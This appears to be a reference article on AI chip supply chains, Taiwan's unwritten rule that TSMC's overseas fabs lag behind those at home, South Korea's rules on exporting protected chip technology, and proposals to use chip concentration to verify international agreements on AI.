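# Export limits on leading-edge chipmaking and the international governance of AI compute

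## How advanced AI chips are made and what governing compute means

Export limits on chipmaking are national rules about which semiconductor machines, designs, skills and investments may leave a country. They affect artificial intelligence because developers train and run the most capable AI systems (frontier AI) on large numbers of specialised processors called AI accelerators. A handful of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States control the hardest steps in making those processors. Governments wrote the rules to protect a national industry or to hold back a military rival. Researchers who work on AI risk have since proposed also using this concentration of suppliers to support an international system in which states count advanced chips, know where they are, and can limit what their owners do with them.

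### One accelerator, from design to server

The Rubin processor from the American company NVIDIA is a useful example because it is current and its production passes through every major chokepoint, meaning a step with few suppliers and no ready substitute. Its flagship form is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack the size of a large refrigerator that holds 72 of the processors. NVIDIA began volume shipments in the third quarter of 2026. In *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) calculated that by December NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 processors.

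NVIDIA designs the chip but owns no factory. Its engineers depend on design software from a few vendors, mainly American firms such as Synopsys and European ones such as Siemens, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano. Purchases of scarce parts are a fair proxy for market share in chip design. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that four American designers (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) bought more than 90% of the world's supply of the special memory and packaging for AI chips in 2025.

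A fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) prints a chip design layer by layer. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch or deposit material along that pattern, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. For the finest layers, fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch company ASML has 100% of the market for EUV machines. Coarser layers need only immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which sends 193-nanometre light through water. Real Instituto Elcano ranks Japan first in ultra-pure materials and says it also supplies critical machinery.

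TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the wafers. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin platform uses TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity at 5 nm and below, with a range of 85% to 95% because the figure analysts usually give may include older 7 nm lines. This capacity share is the relevant figure for AI chips. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue is lower, at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), but that market also includes mature chips for televisions and power supplies.

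High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Each Rubin processor needs eight stacks, so one rack needs 576. Three firms make HBM at scale: SK Hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and Micron, which is American. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, SK Hynix had 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that it passed SK Hynix in the third quarter, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The two South Korean firms' combined share changed little, from 79% in mid-2025 to 83% in mid-2026.

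Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a shared layer of fine wiring, and a packaging failure can ruin all of them. Epoch AI estimates that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it is sold. Nearly all high-end accelerators go through CoWoS, and TSMC expanded its capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later. Capacity will likely reach about 100,000 by the end of 2026.

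Packaging is also the step closest to having alternative suppliers. NVIDIA is adding capacity at Amkor, an American company, and SPIL, a Taiwanese one. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, describes rival techniques from SPIL and ASE, another Taiwanese company. But in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of AI treaty enforcement, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory see no alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield. Packaging of ordinary chips is far more dispersed, across China, Malaysia, Vietnam and elsewhere, so general packaging statistics are a poor guide to AI chip packaging.

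In the last step, Foxconn and other manufacturers build the finished accelerators into servers. *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* (Lee, 2026) describes a Taiwanese server industry that ships Google's and Amazon's custom machines alongside NVIDIA's. Blocking access to chips at this step would be difficult, because assembly takes less scarce technology than the earlier steps and Foxconn has plants in many countries. Regulators could reasonably count chips at this step, though, because each accelerator is installed in a specific rack for a specific buyer.

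Memory and packaging probably limited the output of AI chips in 2025, although Taiwan's logic fabs are usually seen as the bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, the four big chip designers took over 90% of HBM and CoWoS packaging that year but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers; most of the other wafers went into phones, computers and other servers. Epoch AI also found that memory had reached 63% of the designers' spending on chip components by late 2025, against 15% for packaging and about 13% for logic dies. An inspector counting HBM stacks would count almost only AI hardware, while one counting advanced wafers would have to separate AI accelerators from phone processors. South Korea's memory plants deserve more attention in the policy debate than they get.

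### Process nodes and the knowledge inside a fab

Export rules often refer to process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology with labels such as 3 nm, N2 or A16. The label once roughly matched a physical dimension of the transistor, but it no longer measures any one feature. The most closely spaced wires on a 3 nm chip, for example, are more than 20 nanometres apart. Companies also label comparable processes differently. Intel calls its newest process 18A, and TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) counts it in the 2 nm class along with Samsung's.

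The leading edge is the newest node in volume production anywhere, which at the end of 2026 is the 2 nm class. According to TechInsights, Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. TSMC has since caught up in volume. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that 2 nm brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, compared with 33% for 3 nm and 28% for 5 nm. Nvidia's Rubin chips are made on 3 nm, a generation behind the leading edge, so a rule that covers only the newest node can miss the process used to make the most important AI chips.

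Running an advanced fab takes know-how as well as machines. A wafer at an advanced node goes through roughly a thousand steps over about three months, and a small drift in temperature, gas flow or exposure at any of them can ruin the chips. Yield, the fraction of chips that work, separates good fabs from bad ones. Engineers raise it by trial and measurement, and since each full trial takes months, a newcomer with identical equipment starts years behind. Samsung and Intel buy EUV machines from the same supplier as TSMC but have much smaller market shares. Scale and customer loyalty explain part of that gap, but accumulated know-how surely explains much of it.

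SK Hynix had trouble aligning data signals in HBM4, its newest generation of HBM, even though it had the machines, the customers and the largest share of the HBM market. According to TrendForce, as cited by 권, customers approved HBM4 late and volume production slipped to the third quarter of 2026.

EUV machines also need ongoing maintenance. Each machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and the debris gradually fouls the mirror that gathers the light. Technicians have to clean or swap parts, recalibrate optics and update software for as long as the machine runs. ASML keeps its own engineers at customers' sites for this work. A government that stops the servicing can therefore degrade a fab that already has its equipment, though how quickly depends on the owner's spare parts and skills.

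### Licences, lists and two kinds of limit

The basic tool of export control is the licence, a government's permission for a particular exporter to send a particular item to a particular recipient, often with conditions on its use. A control list sets out which items need a licence. Each entry describes goods, software or technical information by measurable properties, so that exporters can check their products against it. Entry 3A090 on the American list, for instance, identifies advanced AI chips by their performance. Depending on the destination, officials either judge each application on its merits or start from a presumption of denial that the applicant must overcome.

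A licence governs only the transfer itself. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineer's review of the field, Ansari (2026) points out that chip export controls assume someone can verify the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

States can restrict five things that a foreign chipmaker might need:

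- Machines, such as lithography systems, along with their parts and materials.
- Know-how, such as process recipes and fab blueprints, which can cross a border in an email. Some countries treat disclosure to a foreign employee at home as an export.
- Services, chiefly installation, maintenance and repair.
- Investment, in either direction: a domestic firm building a fab abroad, or a foreign one buying a domestic chipmaker.
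- The movement of skilled people, for example by barring engineers from taking a protected process to a foreign competitor.

If a state controls only the first, a determined buyer will look to the others. Used machines and poached engineers can partly substitute for each other.

Export limits on chipmaking are of two kinds. A retention rule keeps the best technology at home, away from allies as well as rivals, as Taiwan does by requiring TSMC's overseas factories to trail the company's best process in Taiwan. A denial control keeps technology from particular states or users, as when the Netherlands, under American pressure, stopped ASML from selling advanced lithography machines to China.

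Retention rules and denial controls are easy to confuse because both use licences and lists, and one statute can serve either purpose depending on how officials apply it. But they have different effects on where chips are made. A retention rule applies even to allies. It limits what TSMC may build in Arizona just as it would limit a plant in a hostile country, so it tends to keep the number of places with leading-edge production small. A denial control restricts a rival and leaves allies free to build. The United States can withhold chipmaking machines from China while trying to attract new fabs to its own territory, and success adds another country that hosts leading-edge production.

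Denial can also be partial. In December 2025 the US government authorised sales of NVIDIA's H200, by then an older chip, to approved Chinese customers. Real Instituto Elcano interprets this as a moving-gap policy, under which China may buy chips that a newer generation has already surpassed. If that reading is right, the aim is a lasting lead over one country, which doesn't require keeping the total number of advanced chips low or knowing where they all are.

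### Compute governance and the argument in four premises

"Compute" means processing power, and compute governance means steering or limiting AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting the chips it runs on. Ansari gives the standard reasons for governing chips rather than data or algorithms. Compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell, and quantifiable in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a processor performs.

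Because computing can be measured, a rule can set a compute threshold and apply only to training runs or chip clusters above it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold can also be a speed. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach the European figure in 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day. Both rules relied on companies' own reports, with no independent check.

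An international agreement between rivals would need that check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an early survey of verification methods, recommends tracking chips from the point of manufacture over searching for secret data centres. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and judge that, given today's handful of fabs, packaging plants and HBM makers, tracking new chips from the fab to the data centre would be technically sufficient to keep them under control. States could halt production if tracking failed.

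Put together, the case that national export limits could support international oversight of AI has four premises:

1. Frontier AI needs many advanced chips.
2. Few places can make those chips.
3. National limits on chipmaking technology help to keep it so.
4. The states that host chipmaking would use their control on behalf of an international regime.

The market shares above make the second premise the best supported of the four for now, but the concentration also has to last. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, so a regime that relied on it would need the concentration to last roughly five and a half to eight years. The first premise could also weaken over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking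 to keep working as thresholds fall, and think finding chips that are already hidden will become intractable first.

The third premise is a causal claim, and a map of the industry cannot establish it. Concentration might result far more from yield, scale and servicing than from any law. If so, a treaty could still use the concentration, but the export limits would have contributed little to it, and repealing them would do the treaty little harm.

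There is the least evidence about the fourth. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Scher and Thiergart write that export controls that concentrate AI chips in fewer countries reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial to verification. But they add that if strong controls preserve the American lead, the United States could govern frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least in the short term, and might not need an international agreement.

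## Taiwan's rule that overseas factories must lag behind

Taiwan's government says that TSMC's factories abroad must run older technology than its factories at home. Officials have stated the rule as either N-1, which requires the newest process abroad to be at least one generation behind the best process in Taiwan, or N-2, which requires it to be at least two behind. TSMC owns most advanced chipmaking capacity, so this should be the national rule most likely to keep that capacity in one place.

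On 8 December 2026 the opposition legislator Liu Shu-pin asked ministers which law contains the rule. The science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, answered that N-2 is "not codified", according to 蕃新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). Premier Cho Jung-tai called it a tacit understanding between government and industry, with no written provision and no timetable. Wu said the government has a representative on TSMC's board and that the company has promised to keep its roots in Taiwan. Liu objected that a rule without a legal basis carries no penalty, so companies could leave if Taiwan became unstable.

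### What the laws contain

The National Security Act is the harshest of the relevant laws. It makes it a crime to steal or leak trade secrets involving "national core key technologies", a list that includes manufacturing processes at 14 nm and below. According to a legal article reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, the list also covers packaging technology and the design of high-performance AI chips. Passing such secrets to a hostile force or a foreign state, including an ally, carries five to twelve years in prison, and taking them for use abroad carries three to ten. But the Act punishes only people who act without authorisation. TSMC owns its process recipes and can authorise a subsidiary to use them, so the Act has little bearing on when the company may bring 2 nm production to Arizona.

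Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act comes closest to being a legal basis for the rule. Legislators amended it in April 2025 to stop critical technology from flowing out, as the lawyer Julie Szu-Yi Lee (2025), in *Corporate Double Exposure*, explains from the legislative record. Under the new text, which appears in English as the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), a company needs approval before it invests in certain countries, in certain industries or technologies, or above a certain amount. The ministry can refuse or attach conditions on any of four grounds:

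- The investment affects national security.
- It would hurt national economic development.
- It affects Taiwan's compliance with international agreements.
- The company has broken labour rules and caused a major dispute that is still unresolved.

If one of these problems appears after the money has gone abroad, the ministry can order corrections and, in serious cases, a withdrawal.

Article 22 does not mention process generations. It leaves the list of countries, technologies and amounts to later regulations. The ministry could write N-2 into those regulations, or impose it as a condition on an individual approval, but the statute requires neither. Legislators left the article's start date to the Cabinet, and Chambers' legal guide *Investing In... 2026* (2026) still said the Cabinet would set it separately.

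Taiwan already reviewed foreign investments before the amendment. Companies needed prior approval for those above NT$1.5 billion, a little under US$50 million, and reported smaller ones afterwards, according to the Taipei Times (2025). TSMC's American projects go through this review in instalments. In July 2026 the ministry approved a transfer of US$20 billion for a fab and an advanced packaging plant in Arizona. This was the sixth such approval and brought the total since December 2020 to US$44 billion, according to 中央社's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). TSMC plans to spend US$265 billion there, so about five-sixths of the money has not yet been reviewed. That gives the government many more chances to set conditions, although each refusal would be harder once the earlier plants are built.

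Taiwan's rules for investment in China are older and stricter. Lee describes guidelines from 2002 that send chip investments there to a Key Technology Task Force, which may include the security agencies. The idea of a generational lag seems to come from these rules. When Premier Cho defended N-1 in the legislature, an opposition member asked whether the N-1 rules that had governed TSMC's Chinese investments should apply equally to its American ones, according to t.media. The lawyer Chen Yen-po said in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan urged to tighten outbound FDI rules amid rising geopolitical tensions* (2025) that only TSMC's fab in Nanjing faces specific restrictions, and that its other overseas investments remain largely outside any regulatory framework. Chen added that the ministry had not yet updated its regulations to match the amended Article 22.

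Taiwan also licenses exports of "strategic high-tech commodities", a list of sensitive goods and technologies, and keeps a blacklist of foreign companies. These controls can deny exports to particular recipients, but they don't require TSMC's overseas plants to lag behind its plants in Taiwan.

### Two years of official statements

No text fixes the rule, and officials' accounts of it have varied. In November 2024 J.W. Kuo, then economics minister, told a legislative committee that TSMC "cannot produce 2nm chips overseas currently" because Taiwan had regulations to protect its technology (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas*). By 10 January 2025 his ministry had reversed itself. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that TSMC would no longer face restrictions on making 2 nm chips in the United States, whereas chipmakers had previously had to keep their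 overseas plants at least two generations behind. "Those were old-time rules," Kuo said (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*). The legislature did not amend Article 22 until April, so the change in those two months was probably to ministry policy rather than statute.

In March 2025 TSMC pledged an extra US$100 billion to Arizona, and worry grew in Taiwan about losing the industry. Officials said the review rules were aimed at China, not the United States, and that advanced processes would stay in Taiwan until at least 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Taiwan reassures on advanced chip review rules*. A month later, as the amendment passed, Premier Cho confirmed that the government wanted an N-1 rule and that it was essentially about TSMC (covered in heise's *Now official*). In late 2025 Lin Fa-cheng, Wu's deputy, announced an N-2 rule.

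On 16 July 2026, TSMC pledged to invest another US$100 billion in the United States. The Cabinet responded that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). It also repeated its "three priorities" principle, which includes keeping the largest production capacity at home, as フォーカス台湾's *TSMCが米国に追加投資 政府「最大の生産能力や最先端技術は台湾に」* (2026) reported. The assurance about technology is weaker than N-2, because a one-generation lag would satisfy it. In December, Wu returned to N-2 and said that it "of course" was in effect.

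Taiwan's government faces opposing pressures from Washington's tariff threats and Taiwanese fears of a hollowed-out industry, and the statements roughly follow whichever was stronger that month. An unwritten rule suits the government because a written one would force it either to refuse an American project or to waive its own law in public.

### Would the rule bind in Arizona?

Whether an N-1 or N-2 rule limits TSMC depends on what counts as a generation. In December, Wu offered a formula that multiplies the current generation's label by 0.7 to get the next, so 3 nm leads to about 2 nm, and 2 nm to 1.4 nm. By this formula A16, a 1.6 nm process, belongs to the 2 nm generation. That is reasonable in engineering terms, because A16 is an improved N2 that delivers power through the back of the chip. But TSMC gives A16 a separate name, and one could equally count it as its own generation.

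N3 was TSMC's most advanced process in Taiwan until N2 entered volume production there at the end of 2025. TSMC had planned A16 for the second half of 2026, but in December Wu still named 2 nm as the most advanced process in mass production, so the table below counts A16 from 2027. TSMC expects to mass-produce A14, its 1.4 nm process, in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan. The first Arizona fab began making chips in late 2024 on N4, a refinement of N5 that belongs to the same generation. The second should start N3 in 2027, and the third should run N2 and A16 by the end of the decade.

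| End of year | Best in Taiwan | Newest in Arizona | N-1 allows (A16 part of N2) | N-2 allows (A16 part of N2) | N-1 allows (A16 separate) | N-2 allows (A16 separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | N3 | N4 | N4 | N7 | N4 | N7 |
| 2025 | N2 | N4 | N3 | N4 | N3 | N4 |
| 2026 | N2 | N4 | N3 | N4 | N3 | N4 |
| 2027 | A16 | N3 | N3 | N4 | N2 | N3 |
| 2028 | A14 | N3 | A16 | N3 | A16 | N2 |
| 2030, if A14 is still the best | A14 | N2 and A16 | A16 | N3 | A16 | N2 |

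The N-1 rule never constrains TSMC's Arizona plants. They comply in every year under either count because TSMC already delays moving new processes abroad to keep costs down. It develops each process in its Taiwanese research centres, starts production nearby, and moves it to American plants years later, once it runs smoothly. heise therefore concluded in April 2025 that the rule would have hardly any effect.

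N-2 is different, at least on paper. The Arizona plant already broke it at the end of 2024, when it made N4 chips while N3 was the best process in Taiwan. Shortly afterward, the ministry announced it was lifting a two-generation restriction. Either officials counted generations differently, or the old restriction had never applied to the United States. Chen's remark about Nanjing suggests the second.

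The next conflict could come in 2027. If A16 belongs to the N2 generation, N3 production in Arizona will be only one generation behind until A14 starts in Taiwan, a period of between a few months and almost two years. If A16 counts as a separate generation, there is no conflict. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*, when Lin announced the rule, that its effect depends on how generations are counted. The problem arises only because TSMC brought forward its second Arizona fab, which in early 2025 was due in 2028, the same year as A14.

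A binding rule would have delayed that fab. When Liu asked Wu about the 2027 date in the legislature, the minister said that Taiwan would start 1.4 nm production in the second half of 2027, ahead of TSMC's own date. Wu may have meant early trial production, but still defended N-2 by citing an earlier date for Taiwan and did not suggest delaying Arizona.

Lin's example stretches the rule further. Lin said TSMC could take its 1.6 nm process abroad once it had developed a 1.2 nm or 1.4 nm process. Going from 1.4 to 1.6 is only one step, even if A16, the 1.6 nm process, counts as its own generation. By Wu's 0.7 formula, a 1.4 nm process at home would permit nothing newer than 3 nm abroad. Lin and Wu both spoke for N-2, but their versions would permit very different factories. Lin also referred to processes TSMC had developed, while Wu referred to processes in volume production, which comes long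 after development.

The third Arizona fab is a harder test of the N-2 rule. If A14 is still Taiwan's best process when that fab opens, the rule forbids A16 there under both ways of counting generations, and N2 as well under Wu's. If a successor to A14 has reached volume production by then, the rule permits everything TSMC has planned. The outcome will depend on how quickly TSMC develops new processes in Taiwan and whether American customers and officials persuade it to speed up in Arizona, as they apparently did with N3.

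The rule matters less for AI chips than one would expect from the argument over 2 nm. N-1 already allows TSMC to make NVIDIA's 3 nm Rubin processors in Arizona, and even the strictest reading of N-2 would delay their production there only until 2028. Both versions cover only process generations, not advanced packaging, which is probably the tighter bottleneck. TSMC's July 2026 pledge covers packaging as well as chipmaking, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026).

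### The 2 nm leak case

Taiwan enforces secrecy much more firmly than the lag. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three engineers over the theft of TSMC's 2 nm process information, the first case brought under the core-technology provisions of the National Security Act. One had left TSMC for the Taiwan unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chipmaking-equipment maker that supplies TSMC. Prosecutors said he had obtained files from former colleagues so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and win orders for TSMC's 2 nm lines.

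In December 2025 prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit with failing to do enough to prevent an employee's theft, though not with ordering it. They asked for a fine of NT$120 million, a little under US$4 million. In April 2026 a court sentenced the Tokyo Electron engineer to ten years in prison, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

Ten years is a heavy sentence for helping a supplier from a friendly country sell better machines to the victim. Prosecutors also suspect a former TSMC executive of leaking secrets to Intel, and they raided the executive's homes in November 2025. In both cases the suspected beneficiary was a company from a country friendly to Taiwan, so this law is a retention rule in the full sense.

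The law may also do more than N-2 to keep chipmaking concentrated, because a rival can get TSMC's know-how by hiring its engineers. The threat of prison makes it riskier for them to take documents along, but it does not stop them from changing jobs and remembering what they learned. A single conviction is also weak evidence of how many leaks the law prevents.

### The silicon shield

The usual justification for keeping the best processes in Taiwan is the "silicon shield". The world economy depends on chips that only Taiwan makes in quantity. A war or blockade would stop production, and an invader could not count on restarting it, since the fabs need foreign parts, foreign servicing and the cooperation of their engineers. The loss would hurt China as well as the United States and its allies, so China has a reason not to attack and the others have a reason to defend Taiwan. Both reasons would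 weaken if TSMC could make its best chips in Arizona.

The claim about China has become harder to defend. American controls already keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers, so China has less to lose at the leading edge than its rivals do. Beijing also claims Taiwan on political grounds that are unrelated to semiconductors and much older than TSMC. China still buys large numbers of less advanced Taiwanese chips, and a halt would hurt Chinese exporters because their foreign markets would collapse. Defenders can cite both points, but N-2 does not protect those older chips.

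The claim about allies has a different weakness: dependence worries customers. In 三立新聞網's *台積面臨地緣政治風險？* (2026), Chenming Hu, a former chief technology officer of TSMC, says that customers around the world want a second source of supply and that the Arizona expansion meets that demand. Hu argues that the industry is not zero-sum and has called for American help to keep Intel in advanced manufacturing. If TSMC refused to build good fabs abroad, its customers would have more reason to pay another company to do so.

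Taiwan's government responds mainly by citing the number of plants TSMC is adding at home. In July 2026, after President Trump reportedly predicted that TSMC's expansion would lift the American share of chipmaking to 50%, economics minister Kung Ming-hsin said TSMC had 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, including packaging plants. Kung said the United States could not reach that number however much it built, according to 中央社's *經長：台積電在台灣將建16座廠 美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026).

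This is a better argument for the shield than the lag is. The first problem for a country cut off from Taiwan would be a shortage of chips, and it would make little difference whether its remaining fabs were one generation behind or two. But neither N-1 nor N-2 limits volume, so TSMC could build as many 3 nm plants in Arizona as it could pay for and still comply with N-1. Wu's other point, that the lead factory for every advanced process will be in Taiwan, also matters more than the exact lag, because the American plants then depend on Taiwanese engineers for each new generation.

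Some critics want the state to do more. Lee Wen-chieh, an economist at National Chengchi University, complains that Taiwan barely has an agency for regulating investment outside China. Three days after TSMC announced its March 2025 pledge, Lee says, the ministry merely denied any involvement, which left the company to bargain with a foreign government alone. A written N-2 rule would at least give TSMC a rule to cite when Washington asks for newer processes sooner. But it would also turn a commercial negotiation into a dispute between Taiwan and the United States, which Taiwan relies on for arms and whose help the silicon shield is meant to secure.

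### Matching American rules on AI chips

Taiwan has been moving faster on denial controls, which American pressure and its own security policy both favor. In June 2025 it blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, China's leading AI chip designer and chipmaker, so Taiwanese firms need permission to deal with them. The blacklist left a large gap because, as of June 2026, selling NVIDIA servers to other Chinese customers without American permission broke American rules but was not in itself a crime in Taiwan. Officials could warn the seller, but prosecutors needed some other offence to bring charges.

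Taiwan's authorities made their first known detentions of suspected AI chip smugglers in May 2026, on charges of falsifying documents. They suspected that the group had already sent at least one batch of servers to Japan and then on to Hong Kong, Taipei Times reported. Smugglers who filed accurate documents would be much harder to prosecute under laws against falsification.

The government's plan would restrict chip sales to every customer in China, probably above a set level of processing power, as the American rules do. Smuggling AI chips to China would then be a crime in Taiwan for the first time. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the plan is part of a trade agreement with the United States, and that in November 2026 the economics ministry was still preparing to align its regulations with the American foreign direct product rule. Under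 that rule, the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology.

A licensing system for finished servers may prove more useful for AI oversight than N-2, because Taiwanese firms assemble many of the world's AI servers and exporters would have to tell an official who is buying them. As reported, though, the plan covers only China, so there might be no such record of servers shipped to Arizona or Japan.

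Taiwan has once tried to use chips as leverage for an aim of its own. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy there, but dropped the restrictions two days later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors, but would need to respond if others harmed its interests.

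## South Korea's approval system for protected chip technology

South Korea, unlike Taiwan, has a detailed statute on taking protected technology abroad. This main law, the Industrial Technology Protection Act, doesn't require overseas plants to lag behind domestic ones. A company that wants to export a listed technology applies to the industry ministry or notifies it, and officials judge the case. A newer law on strategic industries adds stricter rules for the most advanced chip processes, including those used to make HBM.

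### How a technology gets protection

The industry minister can designate a technology as "national core technology" if leaking it abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. The *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*, published in translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2023), sets out the procedure. The minister, or the ministry responsible for the field, selects a candidate after considering the products' market share, research trends and the value of letting the technology spread. Designations must be kept to the minimum necessary. A committee of up to 25 members, including senior officials, a nominee of the intelligence service and outside experts, then deliberates, and companies that hold the technology can ask to be heard. Once the minister announces the designation, holders must restrict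 access to the relevant sites, manage staff turnover and sign confidentiality agreements.

The rules for exporting protected technology depend on whether state research money helped to develop it. If it did, the holder needs the minister's approval, and officials consider both national security and the economy. If not, the holder only has to report the export in advance. The minister can still stop a reported export or order the holder to reverse it, but only if the export is likely to have a material effect on national security.

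The system defines "export" broadly. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim lists twelve acts that the ministry's rules and guidelines count as exports. They include sending data, guiding a foreign company's technicians, posting staff abroad for long periods, and letting a foreign company view files in cloud storage. Giving technical documents to a foreign government for certification also counts, which could matter for international inspectors.

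The strategic-industries law, the *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022), requires approval regardless of who paid for the research. Any technology designated as strategic automatically becomes a national core technology too, and one approval covers both laws. The funding test therefore matters only for technologies on the core list that are not advanced enough for the strategic list. Designation also gives companies access to subsidies, faster permits and special industrial zones.

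### The chip technologies on the lists

The ministry sets the technical limits in public notices. The table lists the main semiconductor entries from its 2023 notices. DRAM is the fast working memory that is stacked to make HBM, and NAND is the slower memory that storage drives use to keep data when the power is off.

| Technology | Core technology: approval if state-funded, otherwise a report | Strategic technology: approval always |
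|---|---|---|
| DRAM design, manufacturing, stacking, assembly and testing | 30 nm class or finer | 16 nm class or finer |
| NAND design, manufacturing, assembly and testing | 30 nm class or finer, or any 3D-stacked type | 128 layers or more |
| Contract manufacturing of logic chips | 30 nm class or finer | 14 nm class or finer |
| Assembly and testing of advanced packages for logic chips | Covered, limited by package type | Covered, limited by package type |

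Other entries cover image sensors and the chips that drive OLED screens. Later revisions mostly concerned other industries. Shin & Kim report that in 2025 the ministry added core technologies in areas such as electronics and aerospace, and strategic technologies in robotics and defence.

The 2023 notices cover the technology behind HBM without naming it. Current HBM uses DRAM finer than 16 nm, and the entries include both stacking and stacked assembly. An SK Hynix or Samsung HBM process therefore needs approval before it goes abroad, even if the company paid for all the research. A similarly titled list of "national strategic technologies" does name HBM, as Asia Business Daily's *HBM Added to National Strategic Technologies* reported, but that list only determines which research earns a larger tax credit.

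### Takeovers and penalties

The rules for foreign takeovers also depend on state funding. A company whose core technology had state support needs approval before a foreign acquisition, merger or joint venture, while other holders of core technology must report the deal. Holders of strategic technology always need approval. According to Shin & Kim, the rules apply when a foreigner acquires at least 50% of the shares, or a smaller stake that makes it the largest shareholder with dominant influence over management. They also apply when a foreigner takes over a substantial part of the business, or gains control over most executive appointments by lending money. The minister may attach conditions to a takeover approval, but the export articles of both laws, at least in their 2022 and 2023 versions, contain no equivalent provision.

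The statutory prison term for stealing or leaking core technology for use abroad is at least three years and can reach 30, South Korea's general limit for fixed terms. Attempts, preparation and conspiracy are also punishable. Amendments that took effect on 22 July 2025 raised the maximum fine, imposed on top of prison, from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (about US$4.4 million), according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*. Courts can now award as much as five times the damage for a wilful violation, up from three times.

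The same amendments made prosecution easier. The 2023 text required intent to use the technology abroad, but knowing that someone will use it there is now enough. Brokers and recruiters who arrange or encourage a leak also commit an offence, as Asia Business Daily's *Police to Launch Intensive Crackdown on Overseas Technology Leakage Crimes* reported. Legislators have since amended the separate espionage offence to cover more leaks to foreign countries, according to Edaily's *반도체·AI 기술유출 막아라* (2026).

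A company that defies an order to stop or reverse an export of core technology faces a penalty of up to 10 million won a day, a little under US$7,000. That amount is trivial for Samsung, so the threat of prosecution probably matters more. There is no separate daily penalty for strategic technology.

In October 2026 the government discussed extending reviews to the sale or closure of overseas subsidiaries and to foreign purchases of technology holders through Korean entities (주, 2026, *국가핵심기술 심사대상 해외법인 매각·철수, 외국인 M&A 확대*). Under the proposals, damages would be at least what the victim had spent developing the technology, and the ministry would get investigators with police powers. Officials planned to put these changes into bills that month.

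### Case-by-case approval instead of a lag

South Korea sets its limits at fixed technology levels, whereas under Taiwan's N-2 rule each new generation at home frees an older one for export. Samsung and SK Hynix passed 30 nm in DRAM more than a decade ago, but the core list still covers that technology. A process stays on the list until the minister removes it, and officials still have a say in almost everything a modern Korean memory plant does.

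But neither law stops the minister from approving any transfer, even of a company's newest process to a foreign plant on the day production starts in Korea. The laws apply to American buyers as well as Chinese ones, so in form they are rules for keeping technology in Korea. How much they keep there depends on officials' case-by-case decisions.

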